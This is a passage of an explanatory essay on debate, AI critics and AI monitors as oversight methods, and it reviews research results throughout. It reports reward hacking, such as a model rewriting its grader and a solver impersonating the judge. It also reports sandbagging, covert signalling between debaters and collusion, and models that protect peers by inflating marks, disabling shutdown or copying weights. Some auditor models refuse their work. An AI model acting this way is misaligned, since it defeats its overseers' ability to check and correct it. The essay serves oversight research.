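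In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claimant says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the claimant must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will therefore reveal a false report at least a quarter of the time. If the claimant says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report could reverse the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let the challenger reject that argument as too sensitive.

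The overall chance of catching a lie falls each time the debate moves down a level. If the chance is a quarter at each of three levels, a single debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64, and 300 debates on the same question catch it more than 99% of the time. Checking every paper at every level would take about 970,000 judgements (99 × 99 × 99).

Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure that uses human judgement only by asking people questions can do substantially better. Highly sensitive arguments therefore remain out of reach unless someone finds another way to use human judgement. Mathematical proofs are often highly sensitive, and for those Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write proofs that software can check.

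The result of Li and colleagues depends much less on rivalry than the original proposal did. The challenger doesn't need to know which parts are false. Its job resembles that of the engineers in Gujarat who repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. An ordinary program that the developer trusts could do much of this job, and a program that picks at random would also be harder to draw into collusion than a second untrusted model.

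### What a safety case needs besides a theorem

A theorem about the best strategy in a game doesn't show that a trained model will follow that strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to establish. In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the system advises the staff but can't run code. Another works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a report, after which the developer resets the datacentre.

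The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
- At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training while the system is in use keeps its error rate below a set limit.
- Mistakes at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

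The theorems mostly support the second claim, and only if human judges reliably reward correct answers. The fourth claim limits the argument to tasks where a few mistakes do little damage. If 1% of 1,000 research reports are false, the company wastes some time, but that error rate is much too high if a single false report could let a model take control of the company's computers.

A model that doesn't play to win would undermine the first claim. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a debater always withholds a strong counterargument to hide it from people, it never earns the reward that would make it use that counterargument more often. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say they don't know how to rule it out. One test they suggest is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence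 that it was already playing as well as it could. But the test is informative only if the other debater is trying to win.

Training can also fail when neither model is holding back. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies, because they no longer meet any. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Collusion between debaters amounts to exploration hacking by both models at once. The two scores in a zero-sum game always add up to the same amount, so two debaters who lie and never expose each other can still each win half the time, with no loss to their combined score. Their scores look just like those of two honest debaters. Each could win more often by exposing the other, but a model that prioritizes a shared aim or a side deal over its score may not do so.

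Debaters who wanted to coordinate would also have a way to communicate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the claimant reports probabilities. Suppose the true figure is 60% and the judge tolerates an error of one percentage point. The claimant could report 60.5% to signal "yes" on some unrelated matter and 59.5% to signal "no". Each report reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the claimant can still win with a correct answer. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this signalling but doesn't eliminate it. They were concerned with what could be learned from what the judge sees, but the other debater sees the same reports and could read the signals too.

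Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from their sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after developing it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who include training during use and design the setting to limit harm.

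Madison's claim about his system was weaker than these theorems about debate. He needed officials who would resist one another, but he did not argue that whoever was right would win each dispute. A president who vetoes a bill for selfish reasons still prevents the legislature from acting alone. In debate, the honest model usually has to win, because the judge's verdict is also the reward that trains the models. If persuasive lies usually win, training will teach both models to lie, however hard they compete.

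The newer procedures are closer to Madison in one respect, because a claimant whose argument is too sensitive to check loses even if it is right. A developer could treat that loss as a veto on the model's action. This would block some good proposals, but the judge would not have to determine which side was telling the truth.

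## Experiments with debate and adversarial review

The theorems about debate assume a judge who applies the rules without error and debaters who play well. Experiments with real judges and debaters usually measure how often the judge picks the right one of two answers. One baseline for comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge of an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. A harder test is whether the judge does better after a debate than with no help.

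### Debates about stories the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges. The nineteen participants, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, debated hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two answers, and what the debaters wrote or quoted. Software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could tell them from invented ones.

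Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a lone adviser argued for one answer. Advisers defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by leaving out the passage that mattered. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. In a debate, the opponent can read a passage that the other debater leaves out, and gains by quoting it.

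Debate lost this advantage when GPT-4, then a leading AI model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 seldom responded to its opponent's points, and it was poor at deceiving judges. When it was the lone adviser, judges were right more often if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%).

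Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on questions from the same collection. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Both human and AI judges benefited:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
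|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate made up for much of the accuracy a judge lost by not reading it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether this would hold when the judge lacked skill rather than access to a text. In three of their nine sets of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four AI models served in turn as judge.

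Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set of questions. When the questions were about an article the judge couldn't see, debate clearly raised accuracy over no help for every judge but the weakest, but giving the judge the article raised it more. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate improved one judge's accuracy slightly and made no measurable difference to another's. The weakest judge did better without help, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

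A debater can give a judge who hasn't read a story the missing facts by quoting it, and checking a marked quotation takes no skill. When the judge can't solve a logic problem, it already has all the facts, so a debater can only offer more of the kind of reasoning the judge has trouble following. Kenton and colleagues studied twelve logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw.

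In Khan and colleagues' results, the quotations helped AI judges more on their own than alongside the arguments, and extra rounds of argument made no difference. Much of debate's early success therefore seems to come from each side having a reason to produce evidence, and less from refutation.

### Stronger debaters before weaker judges

Debate can help people supervise models that surpass them only if it works when the judge is much less capable than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on this gap in capability. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They took models' ratings for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They then had models of different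 strengths play four games, each with one side trying to provide oversight and the other trying to defeat it.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

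Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest rate, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would score by guessing, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens, and the one for debate levels off near 50%. Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from trend lines fitted to their games. The calculation allows for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, but they did not run the whole chain.

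The trends for debate are more encouraging than the 51.7% figure. More capable judges picked the true side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. With backdoored code, by contrast, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the reviewer, because more capable saboteurs were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by less capable models.

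In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much newer debaters and gave human and AI judges similar tests. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or supported exploratory research. The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

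Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a lone adviser, made no real difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). On related questions that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose about half as much, from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. These results favour debate over consultancy, but 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Groups of human judges did better, reaching 65.3% under a weighted vote.

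AI judges gave mixed results. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance might explain the fall. Both models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate had less room to raise their accuracy than the human judges' and more room to lower it. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. These results make debate harder to use in training, because developers cannot have people judge millions of debates.

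### Training models to win

All these debaters were finished models following instructions. The original proposal was to train models by rewarding the winner, which could make them better at finding flaws or at fooling the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself on comprehension questions about a hidden text. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only procedure they tried in which making the debater stronger significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

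Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since run a harder test without hidden information, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model to act as both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver's solutions were wrong. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

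They compared this with training the solver against the judge alone, and with training it on the correct answers, which roughly shows the best achievable result.

| Source of the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic's effect later in training matters more than the gain of two percentage points. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward from the judge kept rising, a clear case of reward hacking. The solver had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That would be valuable on tasks where nobody has the correct answers, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

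The critic's behaviour shows that a reward can give a model a strong motive to oppose another model, even one with identical weights. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way whether it was told to be fair or to attack. The reward was for winning, and the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems as well as to point out steps the solver had skipped.

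In early trials the critic also learned to write very long criticisms, because these swayed the judge, and it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit, which they set at between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

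When the judge was weakened by cutting down its reasoning, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the ordinary judge's level, although the solver used its reply partly to shout back in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that used easier problems. The solver became more accurate there too, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

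### Critics of code and answers

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial review at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained critic models to describe problems in model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human reviewers' in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of that data wasn't code.

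The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to change working code unnecessarily. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a weaker AI judge can make good use of a critic. One copy of a stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the first copy defended its answer and there was no critic.

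The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 score when Elasky and colleagues added a critic. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
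| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. So these critics helped the judges find real faults without persuading them of many false ones.

Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the difference. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the last two. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

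Further rounds of reply made no measurable difference in this experiment, though a reply had helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training. This is probably because Elasky and colleagues' critics were not rewarded for winning and were free to agree, so there was less bluffing for a reply to expose. Their result is good evidence for getting a second opinion, but ambition contributed little to it. The critic was useful because it was competent and had not been asked to defend the answer.

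A critic may also find a fault but fail to get the judge to act on it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic directly on the correct answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. In Madison's terms, this critic had a motive to argue for the truth and could recognise errors, but its means of correcting them depended on the judge.

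### Whether winning rewards persuasion more than truth

Debate rewards a model for convincing the judge, and some ways of convincing people work whether or not the claim is true. This worry has grown as models have become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

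These findings show that a model can persuade people, which matters for debate because the judge is a person or a weaker model. But the persuaders had no rival in the conversation to contradict them, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. The studies also measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, not whether their beliefs became more accurate.

The best evidence that having an opponent makes a debater's persuasive skill help the judge comes from Khan and colleagues, who held a tournament among twenty AI debaters. They found that a debater was more persuasive when it had the right answer. As debaters became more persuasive overall, this advantage grew and judges became more accurate. With lone advisers, judges made more mistakes when the adviser was more persuasive.

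Later results support a weaker version of that claim. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also found that the right answer had an advantage with every debater they tested, but the advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only a little. They also let the leading speaker choose its own side, as a model answering real questions would. A lone adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong choices, but also made it doubt right ones more. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar trade-off with AI judges assessing claims about Covid and the climate. A lone adviser could help more than a debate when it was right, but did far more harm when it was wrong.

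The right answer's advantage may come partly from how models are trained. Most debaters in these studies had training that encourages honesty, which may make them bad at lying, as GPT-4 was in 2023. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This favors the right answer when the model's belief is correct, but the wrong one when the model is sincerely mistaken. A model trained to deceive might have no difficulty lying at all.

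Carro and colleagues had judges discuss cases among themselves, with more worrying results. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different kinds of judges. These results concern judges rather than debaters, but they are a reason to doubt that truth has a natural advantage in discussion.

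The evidence suggests that persuasive skill favours the truth when the judge can check the debaters' claims, and that this effect shrinks or disappears as checking gets harder. The marked quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiments made checking easy. Limits on length probably also help. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage to how much information they could produce quickly, and coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A judge facing many claims can check only a few of them, so a word limit may protect the judge even if it seems to handicap honest critics.

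### Opponents with no reason to cooperate

Almost every experiment here assigned the models to oppose each other. In most of them, each debate stood alone and the models had nothing to gain by sparing an opponent. The results therefore show what opposition can achieve once it exists, but they provide very little evidence about whether two untrusted models would keep opposing each other if they shared an aim that mattered more to them than winning. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might collaborate to deceive the judge, and set the problem aside.

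The 2026 training experiment comes closest to a test. Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so the critic was supposed to defend the solver when it was wrong. At first the models often complied. The solver made unexplained leaps to false answers, and at one point wrote that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer", while the critic accepted plainly flawed mathematics as sound. But the reward still went to whichever model convinced the judge. The solver gradually stopped following its instructions and solved the problems, and its best accuracy roughly matched that of an ordinary debate with the same weakened judge. The critic kept making up errors, many of which the judge still believed.

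So a reward for winning can break up an alliance that rests only on instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the models had no reason to pursue the aim except their instructions. They leave for later work the case of a model that learned during training to mislead and might value misleading more than the reward.

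## Experiments with models that monitor other models

In a debate, each model can gain by exposing the other. A monitor usually has no opponent to point out suspicious passages, so it has to recognise misconduct by itself, including misconduct that the other model would not have recognised as a mistake, and then report it.

### Finding misconduct in logs

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had been using AI monitors to look for cheating in its tests, but it didn't know how much they missed. To find out, it built the collection of labelled logs described in *MALT* (2025). The collection holds 10,919 logs of agents working on software and research tasks, and people checked 2,690 of them.

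METR was mainly interested in reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). It found 103 logs in which agents had cheated without prompting. It found no unprompted examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it produced some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its tasks. A second model then edited the logs so that Claude appeared to have done this without instructions.

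Each monitor scored each log from 0 to 10. The developer chooses the score at which a log counts as suspicious, and a lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more logs that contain none. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, by the political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026), repeated the test a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking but still only around 80% of the sandbagging.

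Models improved a great deal in that year but got hardly any better at catching sandbagging, probably because some of the evidence isn't in the logs. An agent that cheats usually leaves the cheat in its code. In one log, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and every auditor Hall and Thompson tried caught it. But an agent that pretends to be weak can leave a log that looks just like a weak agent's. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from the monitors, the monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but stayed about as good at detecting reward hacking. METR suggests that finding real sandbagging may require comparing a model's performance across many tasks, which a monitor with a single log can't do.

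The sandbagging figures probably also overstate how well the monitors would detect real sandbagging. METR warns that its staged examples are often obvious and that a model with its own reasons to underperform might be much subtler. The monitors sometimes missed even obvious misconduct. One agent tampered openly in its code with the clock that timed its program, and the monitor gave the log a score of 0. However, METR made little effort to tune its monitors, and it expects better instructions and training to help.

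### What false alarms cost

When most agents behave properly, a monitor with a false-positive rate of only 5% can still flag more good logs than bad ones. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100,000 logs, of which 2% are bad, and its monitor catches 98% of the bad ones. The monitor flags 1,960 of the 2,000 bad logs and 4,900 of the 98,000 good ones, so only about 29% of the flagged logs are bad. The table shows how much this share depends on how common misconduct is.

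| Share of logs that are bad | Bad logs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,600 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

More than half of the logs METR's reviewers checked contained labelled misbehaviour, so a monitor's flags would be correct far more often on those logs than in ordinary use.

The monitor still saves a lot of work. If checking a log takes ten minutes, checking the 6,860 flagged logs in the 2% case takes about 1,140 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 for all 100,000. But the monitor misses 40 bad logs, so nobody checks them. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not feasible where catching almost every case is very important.

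They think the auditors are much more useful for estimating how common misconduct is. False alarms don't bias the estimate if the company knows how often they occur. In the example, the monitor flags 6.86% of the logs. It would flag 5% if every log were innocent, which leaves 1.86%. Dividing that by 0.93, the difference between the monitor's detection rate and its false-positive rate, gives the true figure of 2%. But if the real false-positive rate is 6% and the company believes it is 5%, it will conclude that about 3% of its logs are bad.

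A second monitor could remove most of the false alarms. If the company investigates only when both monitors flag a log, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 4,900 to 245, while catches fall only from 1,960 to about 1,921. But if the second monitor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, false alarms stay at 4,900 and catches at 1,960.

### Monitors that share mistakes

Measuring how far two models share mistakes is harder than counting how often they agree, because good models agree mostly by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both be wrong on 1%. In a third of the cases where both are wrong, they will pick the same wrong option by chance. So accuracy alone would make them agree about 81.3% of the time.

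Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the agreement beyond that level with the most there could have been:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than their accuracy would predict, and a score of 1 means they always give the same answer. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also accounts for how confident each model is in each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as complete opposites.

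The researchers used CAPA to measure how closely nine AI judges resembled the models whose written answers they marked without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

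Earlier research had shown that models overrate their own outputs, and some public leaderboards responded by excluding the judge model from the rankings it produced. If judges also favour models that resemble them, this precaution isn't enough.

This bias does not require anything like loyalty, because a judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on a much larger scale. Its judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

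Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

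Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who sit the same exam also tend to choose the same wrong answers. The comparison therefore shows that the models' errors are not independent, but it does not show that the models are more alike than a group of human inspectors would be.

A developer could try to give a monitor Madison's "will of its own" by using one that another company trained. But on the leaderboard with 71 models, two models from the same company matched on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they compared only models from different developers. Separate training may therefore remove a monitor's motive to protect the model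 it checks, which is what Madison's condition concerns, but it does much less to keep a capable monitor from missing the same errors as that model.

A developer also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a weaker monitor with more unusual errors, because that monitor will probably catch fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each judge with each model it will assess, on questions with known answers. These tests at least show how much independent information the judge adds.

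Both studies used exam-style questions or similar material, and neither tested whether monitors overlook the same misconduct. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation they found between similarity and lenient marking doesn't prove that one causes the other. MALT has some relevant evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the staged sandbagging, and monitors based on Claude models did rather poorly, while the best monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5. METR suspects this difference arose because it gave every monitor the same instructions. Monitors detected sandbagging equally well whether or not they were told which model had produced a log. That is weak evidence against favouritism towards a named model, but it doesn't show whether monitors share blind spots. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the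 same company.

### Whether a model will report on a peer

A monitor that recognises a problem may still not report it. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related situation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave one model a task, such as assessing another model's work, in which following the instructions would lead to the other model being shut down.

The experiments are set at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In one, the assessor marks twenty of the other model's answers, which the researchers chose so that the other model would fail. In others, the assessor can change the setting that controls the shutdown, or has to clear a server that holds the other model's weights. Nobody asks the assessor to protect the other model. Company files or a summary in the assessor's memory describe how well the two have worked together and give a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or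 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected another model. They inflated its marks, disabled its shutdown, copied its weights to another server, or behaved correctly only when they expected people to be watching. They did so more often for a trusted partner, but they also did so for one with a record of being uncooperative. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, an article for *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) reports the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone.

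Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. An open refusal still obstructs the developer, but at least the developer knows the assessment is missing, whereas an inflated score looks like a real one. In Hall and Thompson's test, two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit logs at all. Nothing suggests they were protecting anyone, and Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have got them to audit the logs.

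An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main experiments on five of the models. In most scenarios, models again protected trusted partners more than untrusted ones, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than twenty in places. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The replication is inconsistent about the number of runs per condition (50 in its text, 100 in its table of settings), but it makes it unlikely that the basic effect was a fluke.

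The replication also tested four models with a human employee facing dismissal instead of an AI facing shutdown. They protected the person about as much as they protected an AI. According to Fortune (2026), Potter and colleagues had suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" as possible causes. The result with human employees favours general reluctance. That is reassuring for people who fear that AI models will side with one another against humans, but much less so for a developer who needs a monitor, because a model that won't report anyone is no more useful for monitoring than one that protects only other AIs.

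Some of the behaviour may be due to incompetence. In the Qwen family, smaller models broke the rules more often than larger ones, and the trust score affected them only some of the time. The smallest didn't read its memory in about half of its runs until the researchers added a reminder. But incompetence can't explain the results for Kimi K2.5, because in 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of a conflict with its instructions and a reason for going ahead.

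Role-play is harder to rule out. In the scenario, the assessor learns that a loyal colleague is about to be destroyed and gets a chance to prevent it. Any model trained on a great deal of fiction could recognise this plot and continue it. The influence of the trust score fits this explanation, since loyalty to a friend makes a better story than loyalty to a rival. The result with human employees fits it too. Potter and colleagues list role-play among several possible explanations, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know the real one.

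Song's team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on an artificial testing program, but it could still depend on the scenarios' story, which was the same. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve *themselves* once the instructions no longer stressed how important their goal was. Song says her instructions never stressed a goal's importance, so such emphasis can't explain her results. But the DeepMind finding shows that a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change how a model behaves.

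Hiding a failure has the same effect whether or not the monitor is only role-playing loyalty, but the reason matters for predicting when it will happen. A monitor that reads thousands of logs from agents it has never worked with gets few of the cues in these experiments, while an agent that manages other agents for months and knows that a poor review means replacement gets most of them. Kahn points out that companies are already starting to have agents supervise and assess other agents.

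The experiments also differ from monitoring because, in most of them, the other model had done nothing wrong. It had only done poor work or was on a server about to close. The experiments leave open whether a model that won't give another a failing grade for poor work would still report one that stole a password.

Researchers who use untrusted models as monitors generally find them useful but cannot accept their reports without checking them. METR used AI agents to analyse a real incident and admitted, in a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, that its methods were not robust to deception by those agents.

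### Detecting collusion from results and from inside the models

Two groups have tried to detect collusion without relying on the colluding models to report it. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a group of agents a shared task, such as scheduling meetings or allocating a hospital's resources. The researchers define each task mathematically, so they can calculate the best result the group could have achieved, and they call the shortfall "regret". Suppose the best possible timetable satisfies 40 requests, but the agents produce one that satisfies 34. If the six unmet requests all belong to agents outside a pair that had been exchanging private messages, the result is a reason to suspect that pair.

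Nakamura and colleagues also have an AI model read the messages, and compare what agents write with what they do. Sometimes agents agree to collude and then don't carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that read only the messages would flag these agents even though they did almost no harm to the shared task. A developer might still want to know about them, since they may carry out the plan later.

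Some ordinary models colluded without special training, particularly when the researchers gave them a secret channel. This supports Drexler's advice to control how models communicate. The method has narrow uses, though, because it works after the event and only for tasks whose best possible result someone can calculate, which excludes a month of software development. It suits comparing several models before a developer chooses one.

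Aaron Rose and colleagues at Oxford look for collusion among AI agents by examining their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes their method. They train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise activations that tend to occur when an agent is colluding. They then combine the results for all the agents in a group, for example by checking whether a few agents' results differ from the rest.

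In one of their tests, an agent playing blackjack counts cards and tips off a teammate through a code hidden in ordinary conversation. An AI monitor that read the conversation could not tell these games from honest ones. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including all the honest ones.

The probes did far better, although Rose and colleagues had trained them on a very different kind of interaction. Each probe's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen colluding game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in each of four model families.

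A probe is also much too simple to have loyalties, so it doesn't need a motive to monitor a model, but someone still has to act on its results.

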